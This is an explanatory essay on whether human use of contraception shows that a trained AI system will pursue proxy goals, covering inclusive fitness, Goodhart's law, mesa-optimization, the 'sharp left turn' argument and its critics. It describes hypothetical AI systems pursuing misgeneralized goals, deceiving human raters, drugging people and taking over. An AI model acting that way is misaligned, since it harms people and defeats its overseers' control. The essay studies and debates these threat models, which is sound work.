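# Contraception, superstimuli and the evolution analogy for AI goals

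## Fitness, proxies and knowledge of causes

Natural selection favored appetites for sex, sweet food and status because people who had them tended to have more descendants in the conditions where humans evolved. People have since learned a great deal about how their bodies work, and they have used much of that knowledge to satisfy these appetites without having more descendants. Contraception is the usual example. Some writers on artificial intelligence take it as a warning about what a capable AI system would do with its own knowledge, while others think the comparison is misleading. Both groups draw on evolutionary biology, the study of metrics and machine learning.

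People use the science of conception mostly to prevent conception. Of the 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 in 2021, 874 million were using modern contraceptive methods, according to WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023). In 2024, nearly 78% of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy used such methods, according to United Nations figures in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. Fertility treatment draws on the same physiology but is far less common. The *ART Fact Sheet* (2025) from ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine, estimates that there are around 4 million treatment cycles a year worldwide, including those at clinics missing from the registries, and reports about 770,000 babies. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate that IVF produced between 10 and 13 million children in the 40 years after the first IVF birth in 1978.

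That is roughly two hundred women using contraception for every treatment cycle. The comparison is crude, because couples who track ovulation at home don't appear in any registry, and many women use contraception to space their children rather than to avoid having them. Still, the ratio would presumably be different in a well-informed species whose members wanted above all to spread their genes.

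### What fitness is

Inclusive genetic fitness is how well an individual spreads copies of its genes compared with others, through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives' reproduction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964 to explain why animals sometimes help others even when this reduces their own reproduction. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal more likely to help them can spread through their offspring. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* notes that it does not matter which body a gene is in, as long as the gene leaves more copies than the alternative version.

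Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if rB > C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient (one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for cousins), B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and C is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Suppose a bird gives up one chick to help a full sister raise three more than she would have alone. Then rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so genes for helping spread. If the help yields only one extra chick, rB is 0.5 and those genes become rarer. Selection favours giving up one chick to help a cousin only if the cousin raises more than eight extra chicks.

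Fitness is always relative to a population. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write an individual's inclusive fitness as

W = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

Here w̄ is the average reproductive success in the population, and Δz is how far the individual's trait departs from the average. The coefficient β₀ is the effect of that departure on the individual's own reproduction, and β₁ is its effect on a social partner's. For a helper, β₀ is −C and β₁ is B, so the bracket becomes rB − C, which gives Hamilton's rule. By this measure, a person with two children does well in a population where the average is one and badly where it is four. Doubling every person's number of children would not change any gene's share of the total.

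Hamilton also credited each offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused it. If a bird raises extra chicks because another bird helped it, those chicks count towards the helper's inclusive fitness, not its own. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, stresses that this makes inclusive fitness a causal property of an organism, a weighted sum of the effects it is responsible for. He agrees with critics that the sum only makes sense if these effects are additive, which is only approximately true in real populations. Wild and West were replying to biologists who want to replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the help an individual receives. The choice between the two matters little for contraception, because on either definition someone who has fewer children and does nothing extra for relatives has lower fitness.

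### Why a drive evolved and what its owner wants

A biologist would explain the human sex drive by saying that ancestors who had one left more descendants, but people asked what they want from sex rarely mention descendants. Both answers can be true. As Symons (1990) insists in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, and such a claim does not settle what anyone is now trying to do.

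Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, built a general account of the mind on this separation. They disagreed with colleagues who explained present behaviour by how it maximised fitness in present conditions. They thought these colleagues confused the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanisms it had produced, and so treated the supposed goal of evolution as the goal of the organism. They described humans as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". An adaptation-executer (now more often spelled "adaptation-executor") acts on drives that were useful to its ancestors' fitness, without aiming at fitness itself.

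Their best illustration comes from Israeli kibbutzim. Children who spend their first years living closely together tend to feel little sexual interest in one another as adults. In ancestral groups those companions were usually siblings, so the mechanism behind this prevented inbreeding. The kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and these children also grew up without sexual interest in one another. The mechanism still responded to early familiarity, but in the kibbutzim early familiarity no longer indicated kinship. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift, which is a change between the situations in which something was selected and those in which it now acts.

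If taste buds tracked fitness, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients should begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* observes. This does not happen, and taste buds have stayed the same while the food supply has changed. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* contrasts the ancestral world, where sugar and fat were the scarcest critical foods, with rich countries, where a surplus of them does harm.

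A system can both execute instructions and try to achieve a goal, since "executes" describes how it works and "tries" describes what its behaviour adds up to. A chess computer only executes instructions, for example, yet it makes sense to describe it as trying to win. A sceptic might conclude that the contrast confuses two levels of description, but the two descriptions make different predictions once the cue and the payoff separate. The chess computer will still play for a win in a position nobody has seen before, whereas the taste for sugar does not adjust when sugar stops being scarce.

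Tooby and Cosmides give two reasons why selection did not produce creatures that aim at fitness directly. The first is that nobody can observe fitness at the moment of acting. Whether an infant's body spends 12% or 14% of its metabolic activity on immune function at six months may affect how many children that person has at 42, but the infant cannot find out the result or compare it with the results of alternatives it never tried. The second is that any decision rule has to rely on cues it can detect, such as sweetness, arousal or a familiar face, and what a cue indicates varies from one environment to another. No cue is reliable in every possible environment, so selection favoured rules based on cues that went along with fitness in past environments. In this debate such cues are called proxies, meaning things that are pursued or measured and that went along with a target in the past but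 are not the target. Technology can now supply some of these cues without what they once indicated, as saccharin supplies sweetness without nourishment.

Opponents of Tooby and Cosmides had replied that people can plan. The biologist Austin Hughes, whom they quote, held that humans can read their social surroundings and work out with reasonable certainty which strategy will maximise inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides accept that planning is an evolved ability, but planning needs goals, and they argue that these come from the old cues. For example, people plan to steal money for opiates, or plan a meal of sweets that will harm them.

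Tooby and Cosmides probably claim too much when they go on to call a general fitness-maximiser impossible. Their argument about cues rules out only a device that works in all conceivable environments. A person who has studied genetics can adopt the goal of leaving as many copies of his or her genes as possible, and can reason, fallibly, about how to do it. But Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites of North America, a religious community averaging more than ten children per family, and remark that hardly anyone shows an interest in copying the simple steps involved. So the evidence supports the claim that people could aim at fitness but mostly want other things.

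### Two ways to miss a target

A separate literature studies what happens when someone pursues a proxy hard. It starts from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types. The four include regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise in the proxy; extremal Goodhart, which comes from pushing the proxy into regions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds; and adversarial Goodhart, which involves another agent with its own goals.

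The remaining type, causal Goodhart, occurs when someone pursues a goal by acting on something that correlates with it but does not cause it. For example, a couple who want a baby might notice that homes with cradles tend to have babies in them, and buy a cradle. The correlation is real, but it exists because people buy cradles when they expect a baby. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that because the link between proxy and goal is not causal, intervening on one may fail to affect the other.

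Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the intervention can fall:

- on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skill and scores on two tests stop telling as much about each other;
- on an intermediate link in the chain that runs from the goal to the proxy;
- on the proxy itself, as when a teacher simply alters the grades.

They add that causal Goodhart does not require a wrong understanding of the relationships, which seems odd after the cradle example. They describe someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model can be right about the current wind and the plan can still fail, because many windmills in one area will slow the wind. The builder lacks causal knowledge in the sense that matters here, which is knowledge of what will change if he acts, as distinct from what usually occurs together.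 He would have built fewer windmills if he had known more about how they would affect the wind.

The teacher who alters grades might want her pupils to learn and somehow believe that better grades will make that happen. In that case she is wrong about causes, and she will stop once someone explains the mistake. But she might instead alter grades because the school pays a bonus for high ones and she wants the bonus. An explanation would not stop her then, because she already knows that altered grades teach nobody anything. Better knowledge of how the school audits its records would only help her alter them more safely. Manheim and Garrabrant note in passing that the case changes if the teacher is an agent under someone else's regulation. They would then classify it as adversarial Goodhart, along with the (possibly legendary) case of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the reward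 for dead ones.

Discussions of the human example often confuse these two failures. Being wrong about causes is a false belief, which knowledge corrects. Someone who understands the causes can still pursue a proxy because they want it, and knowing more won't change that, though it may help them pursue it more efficiently. People who use contraception are like the teacher who wants the bonus, because they don't believe that protected sex leads to children.

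The parallel is limited because the school wanted its pupils to learn, whereas natural selection doesn't want anything. Describing selection as disappointed makes the mistake that Tooby and Cosmides criticized. Contraception is a failure only if judged by genetic fitness, and the people who use it generally get what they wanted.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between knowledge and goals. One act of sex gives 10 units of pleasure, and a child takes away 33 units through effort, expense and lost sleep. A person can have unprotected sex regardless of the date, have sex with contraception, or time unprotected sex to ovulation. Net pleasure is 10 minus 33 times the expected number of children.

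| Choice | Pleasure | Expected children | Expected cost | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected sex | 10 | 0.03 | 0.99 | about 9.0 |
| Sex with contraception | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | about 10.0 |
| Sex timed to ovulation | 10 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The units are arbitrary, but two of the probabilities are roughly realistic. The chance of pregnancy from one act in a fertile couple is about 3%, according to *Is Low Male Fertility Adaptive?*; births would be somewhat fewer. For timed sex, the classic source is *Timing of Sexual Intercourse in Relation to Ovulation* (Wilcox, Weinberg and Baird, 1995), in which 221 women planning to become pregnant collected urine specimens every day. The chance of conception rose from 0.10 five days before ovulation to 0.33 on the day itself. Two-thirds of the pregnancies ended in live births, which gives about 0.22 births for the best day. *Maximizing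 the effectiveness of 1.5 mg levonorgestrel for emergency contraception* uses different estimates, also by Wilcox, that count only clinical pregnancies and peak at 0.29 and 0.27 on the two days before ovulation. The sources disagree about the best day, but 0.2 is a fair round figure by either set of estimates. The contraception figure assumes that the method prevents 99 pregnancies in 100.

A hypothetical pleasure-seeker who does not know that sex leads to children values sex at 10 and abstinence at 0. A hundred acts of sex produce three children on average. The person does not want descendants, but the sex drive produces them anyway, which is enough for selection to favor it.

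Suppose this person now learns reproductive biology and can get contraception. The informed pleasure-seeker compares 9.0 for sex without regard to the date, 10.0 for sex with contraception and 3.4 for timing, and picks contraception. The expected number of children from a hundred acts falls from three to 0.03. Now suppose a fitness-seeker, a person who aims at genetic fitness itself, learns the same things. The last column of the table no longer affects the decision. The informed fitness-seeker compares 0.03, 0.0003 and 0.2 expected children per act for the same three options and picks timing, which yields between six and seven times as many as sex without regard to the date. Both people have learned the same facts, so the difference in their expected number of children comes from their goals.

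Mistakes about causes are different. A pleasure-seeker who has heard that the days around ovulation carry no risk of pregnancy, and times sex accordingly, gets 3.4 units when 10.0 were available. Correcting the mistake fixes this at once, but it also lowers the expected number of children from 0.2 to 0.0003. Learning a fact can therefore benefit a person while greatly reducing their fitness.

Contraception beats unprotected sex for the pleasure-seeker whenever a child takes away units, and whether it takes away 33 or some other number affects only the margin. If this person would enjoy having a child, so that a child adds 33 units instead of taking them away, the three choices come to about 11.0, 10.0 and 16.6, and the pleasure-seeker picks timing, as the fitness-seeker does. Patients at fertility clinics are presumably in this position. Wanting children is a human drive too, and an invented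 table can't show how strongly it pulls against the others in real populations, where birth rates have many causes.

The example also makes the fitness-seeker's reasoning look sounder than it is, because the expected number of children from one act is itself only a proxy for inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness depends on whether those children survive and reproduce, and on what the parent does for nieces and cousins. So a careful fitness-seeker would sometimes use contraception to space births.

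### Terms from machine learning

Gradient descent is the standard way of training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each number would affect that error, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, and the training program scores the result and adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward. For chatbots, it often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's ratings to predict which answers humans will prefer.

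A reward model can contain the same kind of mistake about causes that the couple with the cradle made. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. Designers can try to teach the reward model the difference by training it on long answers that are bad.

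Natural selection, breeders and training procedures are all selectors, meaning that each determines which variants persist. In humans, a second process runs inside natural selection. This is within-lifetime learning, the changes that experience makes in one brain, as distinct from genetic change across generations. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes reproductive fitness as a slow outer signal that trains a faster learner, the brain. In an example from *Willpower, Human and Machine*, hunger came from evolution, but the hungry person worked out that they should go to the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese.

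Reward, in this technical sense, is a number that the training program uses to alter a system. The finished system might want reward, want something that accompanied reward during training, or have nothing that could properly be called a want. The definition doesn't settle which, just as knowing why humans have a sex drive doesn't settle what any particular person wants.

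## The case that greater capability serves proxies

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that our brains are independent enough of our genes to rebel against them, and that "we do so in a small way every time we use contraception". *Rebellion*, a blog post, quotes the passage approvingly as a definition of contraception. The word "rebel" is slightly misleading, because rebels know what they are defying and most people who take the pill aren't thinking about their genes.

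Dawkins saw contraception as good news because it showed that people need not do what would spread their genes. Some writers on AI find the same fact alarming, because in their analogy AI developers take the place of the genes, and an AI might likewise not do what its developers want.

### How the example became an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), laid the groundwork for this case in two essays from 2007. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* he compares an evolved drive to a screwdriver. The purpose of turning screws was in the designer's mind and is not part of the tool, which won't reshape itself to fit a different screw and can be used by a murderer as a weapon. Similarly, the history that produced a taste for sugar is separate from what the taste leads people to do now. Yudkowsky says that he likes chocolate,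 wishes it were less harmful, and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. He knows why he has the taste and what it does to him, and he uses all this knowledge to plan how to keep it.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection didn't produce people who care only about fitness. Such people would have sex only to reproduce and would stop eating sweets once sweets did them harm. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they used more resources than they contributed. Tooby and Cosmides thought a general fitness-maximiser impossible, but Yudkowsky thinks one could exist in principle. An agent that valued reproduction, and knew that starving prevents it, would eat even if it didn't feel hungry.

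Yudkowsky argues that no such creature evolved because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. An animal cannot foresee that fat eaten in autumn will keep it alive to mate in spring, so selection favoured brains that found fatty food rewarding straight away. When early humans began to plan, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding. Adding planning to the existing reward system was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around inclusive fitness, a concept that no human had before the twentieth century. Selection for fitness alone therefore produced many different drives, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

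He adds that a human engineer who invented a planner would have written the goal in explicitly and thrown out the old rewards. This is in tension with how he later used the example. If people have a jumble of desires because selection can't redesign a brain, engineers who can redesign their systems might avoid the problem. To apply the lesson to AI, one has to show that the people who train neural networks can't write goals in either.

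Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied much of the vocabulary for doing so. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's numbers. If the network it finds also searches, say through plans, they call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion led to good scores during training.

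"Risks from Learned Optimization" draws an analogy in which natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. A decision not to have children may be a case where their objectives differ. The paper puts little weight on the analogy, and a footnote calls it evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof" but says it probably won't stand up to intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that something can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

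Yudkowsky relied on the example much more heavily in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In point 16 he argues that training a system hard on an exact measure of error doesn't give it an internal copy of that measure that it keeps pursuing in new environments. He cites human evolution as evidence, saying "it is what happened in the only case we know about". Point 15 concerns when the link between human drives and fitness broke. By his reckoning, humans were some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise when they took up farming, and even farming did not immediately break that link. Contraception came much later, in a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of selection, and many other regularities of the ancestral environment stopped holding at about the same time. If AI follows this pattern,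 good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave.

The most quoted version comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He observes that apes ate and mated because they felt like it, and could not have done so by reasoning about genes. Humans can reason about genes, but still don't eat or mate on that basis. "Instead, they invent condoms", and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with calculations about fitness.

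He then imagines a company that trains a system in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and concludes that alignment was easy. Later the system becomes able to master fields far from its training, such as biotechnology. Its skills carry over to these fields but its trained restraint does not, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". He says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not count against this prediction, and admits that people who doubt it now may go on doubting it until it is too late. He dislikes this feature of his view, which makes the view hard to test.

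Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", gives two reasons why selection for a result produces odd desires, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). One is chance, as with the peacock's tail. The other is that selection shapes behaviour only indirectly. It favoured a liking for sugar rather than a desire for energy, and people later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, developers can reward an AI for answers that people approve of but can't install a desire to help. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's conclusion that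 nobody gets the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping".

### The argument in numbered steps

People who expect disaster from AI mostly did not get there by deduction. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* describes their view as a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence. Numbered premises still make it easier to see which parts rest on the human example:

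1. (Humans) Selection favoured people's ancestors according to how well they spread their genes, but it produced drives for food, sex and status, with no general desire to spread genes.
2. (Humans) As people gained causal knowledge they used much of it to satisfy those drives without having more descendants, and learning about fitness did not make them want it.
3. (Humans and AI) The reason is general. A selector that acts only on results, in a limited range of situations, cannot tell apart the different goals that produce the same results there.
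4. (AI) Training is a selector of this kind, and developers can neither write a chosen goal into a network nor reliably check which goal it has.
5. (AI) A more capable system will meet or create situations in which its own goal and the intended goal call for different actions.
6. (AI) In those situations, experience will improve its beliefs and plans without moving its goal towards the intended one.
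7. (AI) So a capable system will, by default, use its knowledge to serve a proxy.

Steps 1 and 2 are history, and the figures on contraception support them fairly well. Step 3 is an explanation of that history, and all the claims about AI depend on it. Yudkowsky expects readers to reply that gradient descent passes more information into a system than selection does. He answers that they have no other case in which an outer process of selection produced a general intelligence. That is true, but we can't estimate from one case how often step 3 leads to step 7, and critics such as Quintin Pope think the two processes differ in the respect that matters.

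### What the world corrects

Step 6 is the most original part of the argument. Hubinger and colleagues have an example that makes it concrete. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red, and its reward is

O_base = 1 if it reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

Now consider a different objective:

O_alt = 1 if it reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In the training mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well, so the scores don't lead training to favour either one. Suppose the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors. If it learned to seek red things, it will go efficiently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the intended one on past training data but not across the situations it may meet later.

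Suppose the agent also believes that left-hand corridors are always shorter, which was true in training but is false in the new mazes. This belief will make it late to the red objects it wants, and it will drop the belief if it can learn at all. Its liking for red causes no such trouble, because the agent gets the red objects it sets out for and has no reason to see walking past the blue door as a mistake.

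Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at false predictions, but not at goals that fit the target only on a limited range of cases. For example, a couple who trust a useless herb to prevent pregnancy will find out that they were wrong, but having only one child won't correct a couple who wanted only one, because they got what they wanted. Soares adds that accurate beliefs and good planning help with almost any goal, so many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think. The goal that this thinking serves remains, in his terms, a free parameter.

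A more capable system would presumably also understand better what its developers intended. But this understanding would not by itself make the system pursue what they intended, just as understanding inclusive fitness doesn't stop biologists from using contraception.

The asymmetry depends on nobody intervening. A developer who noticed the agent collecting red objects could put blue doors in the training mazes, and further training would then penalise the wrong goal. Natural selection also still acts on human wants, but over generations, while people learn within years. So step 6 holds where correction has stopped or is slower than the system's learning. Soares grants that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee such problems and adjust the training.

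Yudkowsky replies, also in MIRI's list, that developers can't correct the failures that matter most. They can't let a dangerous system try to kill its operators, mark the attempt as an error and train again. They have to train in safe conditions and rely on the result carrying over to unsafe ones. Human ratings are also an unreliable guide to the target, because a system can earn high marks by deceiving the raters.

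In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviews the case that capabilities generalize farther than alignment and the opposite case. He attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI will be and how closely people will supervise it. He is mostly pessimistic. His explanation fits the maze, where the agent's preference for red does damage only if nobody is watching where it goes or nobody can stop it.

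### Would you give up beauty for more offspring?

Many people object that humans do care about having children, and often care a great deal. Soares, who posts as So8res, replied in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that the objection runs three claims together:

- Humans are not literally maximising genetic fitness, and regularly trade it off against other things.
- If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
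- AIs will not by default share a significant part of the universe with humanity out of a spirit of cooperation.

He hopes the claim about humans is uncontroversial, argues for the one about goodness, and sets aside the one about cooperation as a separate topic.

Soares proposes a thought experiment to test the claim about humans. Someone tells you that your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art is an inefficient way to serve your fitness. They offer to replace it with a module that uses calculation to steer you more reliably to safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that losing your taste in art would put off potential mates, they will make you just attractive enough to compensate. Someone whose goal was fitness would accept at once. Soares says he would refuse, and asks readers whether their own objections have anything to do with how many descendants they would have. In a harsher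 version, someone kills you and uses your atoms to build an entity that does nothing but spread your genes.

The test works for its purpose, though some of the reluctance may come from distrust of anyone who offers to operate on one's brain. Soares himself mentions a better objection, that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. That would mean human drives served fitness rather well in the conditions that shaped them, but not that people want fitness. Soares makes the same point about parents, who would probably still love their children if the children moved their minds to computers and left their genomes behind.

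The claim about goodness is much harder to establish. Soares argues that a mismatch too small to notice under ordinary conditions grows when a powerful system pushes its objectives to extremes. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the objectives. In an invented example, an AI divides 100 units of resources between what humans value, which it weights at 0.9, and something else, which it weights at 1. If each further unit is worth as much to it as the last, it puts all 100 units into the other thing, even though the weights are almost equal. If it has diminishing returns (a logarithmic utility for each), it puts about 47 units into what humans value and 53 into the other thing.

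Most human appetites level off. People who love food still stop eating when they are full, and many people who use contraception have two children and are glad they did. So the human example gives little support to the idea that an AI would devote all its resources to its proxy. Soares needs a separate reason to expect that an AI's wants would not level off too.

### A weak reading and a strong one

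In a long online exchange, a critic and a defender of the argument found that they had been reading it differently. On the weak reading, selection favoured drives that reliably led to a certain result in the old environment. Those drives persist in the new environment, where their results can differ by an unknown and possibly large amount. On the strong reading, the human record is evidence that an AI will by default end up catastrophically far from its target.

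The critic, who thinks that people still mostly pursue what selection favoured in them, accepted the weak reading and rejected the strong one. The defender answered that the weak reading is the whole argument and worrying enough. Some drives, such as blinking, amount to fixed behaviours. Others, such as curiosity, altruism or the fear of death, leave almost entirely open how to satisfy them, and people work out what to do by reasoning. New facts can therefore suddenly change what people do. For nearly all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then people wiped out smallpox within a few generations without evolving any new drive.

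The critic replied that an ancient tribe would have understood the story and cheered the doctors. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations in that way, humans would generally be happy with the result. But the tribe would cheer because it shares the doctors' fear of disease. Developers might not share such a drive with an AI that had learned a proxy, so it is only somewhat reassuring that humans easily understand their ancestors.

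Another participant brought up sperm banks. Some donors have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense. Clinics need few donors, so most men couldn't do this, but hardly any even apply. The critic answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured a wish to visit them. That explains the behaviour, but it also fits the weak reading exactly, since on that reading drives suit the old opportunities and don't respond to a new one, however large the gain in fitness. It gives no estimate of how far an AI would drift or how much harm the drift would do.

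### From drift to catastrophe

People who use contraception are not in a struggle with natural selection for control, and natural selection is not an agent that could resist them. The book's conclusion that everyone will die therefore depends on several premises that the human example cannot support.

This case requires an AI to pursue its goals persistently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program wants to win. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious in 2019, writing that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

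The AI's abilities would also have to go far beyond human ones. MIRI argues in its introduction to the subject that they could, because evolution never optimised human brains for science, the width of the birth canal limited their growth, and an AI could modify itself.

Most of the goals an AI might have would then have to be bad for people. *The problem* (2025) explicitly claims this, and adds that not knowing an AI's exact goals is no reason to think good and bad outcomes are equally likely. The book gives the example of orangutans, which most people wish well, but whose forests people destroy anyway because they want the land. This is a better analogy for the danger than contraception because a weaker party gets hurt, though orangutans had no say in what humans came to want.

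The AI would also have to overcome human defences, and Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies can guard the files that make up a model, laboratories can tighten their security, and cheaper AI systems can monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises one of the book's central arguments. In his view, a safe path involves enough control over both the motivations and the options of AIs to make use of their labour. A somewhat wrong goal need not be fatal on this path, because the AI's options are also limited.

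Finally, natural selection was too slow to correct human goals, and the analogy holds only if correction fails in AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system strong enough to take over, so that methods tested on the weak ones fail when they are needed. Kraus doubts that the break will be so clean. He also finds it implausible that the world would approach it as carelessly as in the book's story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis and that its makers release with no real safety testing. Real developers can pause training to test a system, and they have to comply with laws such as Europe's AI Act. Tests and laws don't guarantee that anyone would catch a wrong goal in time, but natural selection had nothing like them.

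## The case that humans still serve their genes

The argument from contraception assumes that people now do badly by the standard of genetic fitness. Yet more than eight billion people are alive, far more than any other ape. Some writers therefore think the human example is good news about AI, or at least not bad news. They differ in their reasons and in what they think natural selection was selecting for.

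### Counting copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) judges evolution by how many copies of human genes exist. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1, which he calls a mild success, and humans a score of more than 10,000. This is his own rough figure, but it is plausible as a count of individuals. It implies that a typical great ape species has fewer than about 800,000 members, and the usual estimates for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are all below that.

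Cannell argues that Soares's point about condoms confuses a detail of the design with the result. Evolution runs many experiments at once and most fail, so it doesn't matter that many individuals leave no descendants. Human drives back one another up, so each can fail in a large share of people without the species failing, which for Cannell would mean extinction or something close to it. He says that a species could in principle have become too clever to reproduce, but that if this happened often, archaeologists would find ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, and they don't.

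The absence of ruins is weak evidence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that there would also be none if human-level intelligence is very rare, or if the first species to reach it usually moves beyond biology, which would leave only one case to observe. Cannell himself grants that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if human ancestors had failed in this way.

The size of the human population is better evidence that humans still serve their genes. People used much of what they learned about cause and effect to grow more food and keep their infants alive, and for thousands of years this gave them more descendants. They did it because they disliked hunger and loved their children. So people can pursue proxies for genetic success for a long time, with rapidly growing power, and still spread their genes, which is easy to overlook if one thinks only about contraception.

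Cannell's critics mostly answered that this won't last. People might one day rewrite their genes or move their minds to computers, and human genes would then survive only if people wanted them to. Cannell replied that forecasts are not evidence, and that using them to show that alignment fails assumes the conclusion. He is right about forecasts of catastrophe, but in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, a commenter called TekhneMakre observes that what people say they want today is already evidence about their goals. TekhneMakre hopes for an end to the era in which life keeps multiplying copies of DNA, and Cannell had said that he too hoped for "some decoupling eventually".

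TekhneMakre adds that growth in numbers is a poor guide to what a species is trying to do. Technology gives people power, which helps with nearly any goal, so creatures with all sorts of goals would acquire it and multiply for a while. Their behavior once they no longer need power for something else is better evidence of their goals.

Cannell's conclusion about AI is more guarded than his title. He thinks a population can do well even if nearly all its members have goals far from the target, because a large group varies less than its members do. He expects something similar of AI if there are many systems and none dominates. He compares the first very capable system taking over the world to one medieval person acquiring powerful magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that this person's world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, which he says leaves a high risk of doom.

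### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

TekhneMakre's main objection, made in the comments on Cannell's essay, is that Cannell misidentifies what evolution optimises for. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not raise the total number of copies. TekhneMakre illustrates this with two imaginary genes. Animals with gene A reproduce slightly more than animals without it, but each copy of A makes every animal in the species reproduce slightly less. Animals with gene B reproduce slightly less than animals without it, but each copy of B makes every animal in the species reproduce slightly more. A spreads until every animal has it, even if the species then dies out, and B disappears. If evolution maximised the total number of copies, it would keep B and remove A.

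Suppose, for example, that carriers of A always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene lowers every animal's reproduction in proportion to how common it is, reaching 20% when all of them have it. When A is rare, carriers leave 1.1 offspring each and non-carriers leave 1.0. When half the animals have it, the figures are 0.99 and 0.9, so the population is already shrinking but carriers still do better. When all of them have it, each leaves 0.88 offspring, and the species shrinks by 12% every generation. At every stage, an animal with the gene leaves more offspring than it would have left without it.

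Trees are a real case of roughly this kind. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. But growing a trunk uses energy, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

Another commenter on Cannell's essay found it absurd to measure success by a gene's share, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and ended up in all ten survivors, would get a perfect score. The commenter is objecting to calling that outcome a success, but TekhneMakre claims only that such genes spread. Cannell's better reply is that groups and species also compete. A gene like A may destroy the populations that carry it, and organisms have evolved defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. TekhneMakre answers that competition within a gene pool shaped humans far more than competition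 between groups or species did, and most evolutionary biologists would agree.

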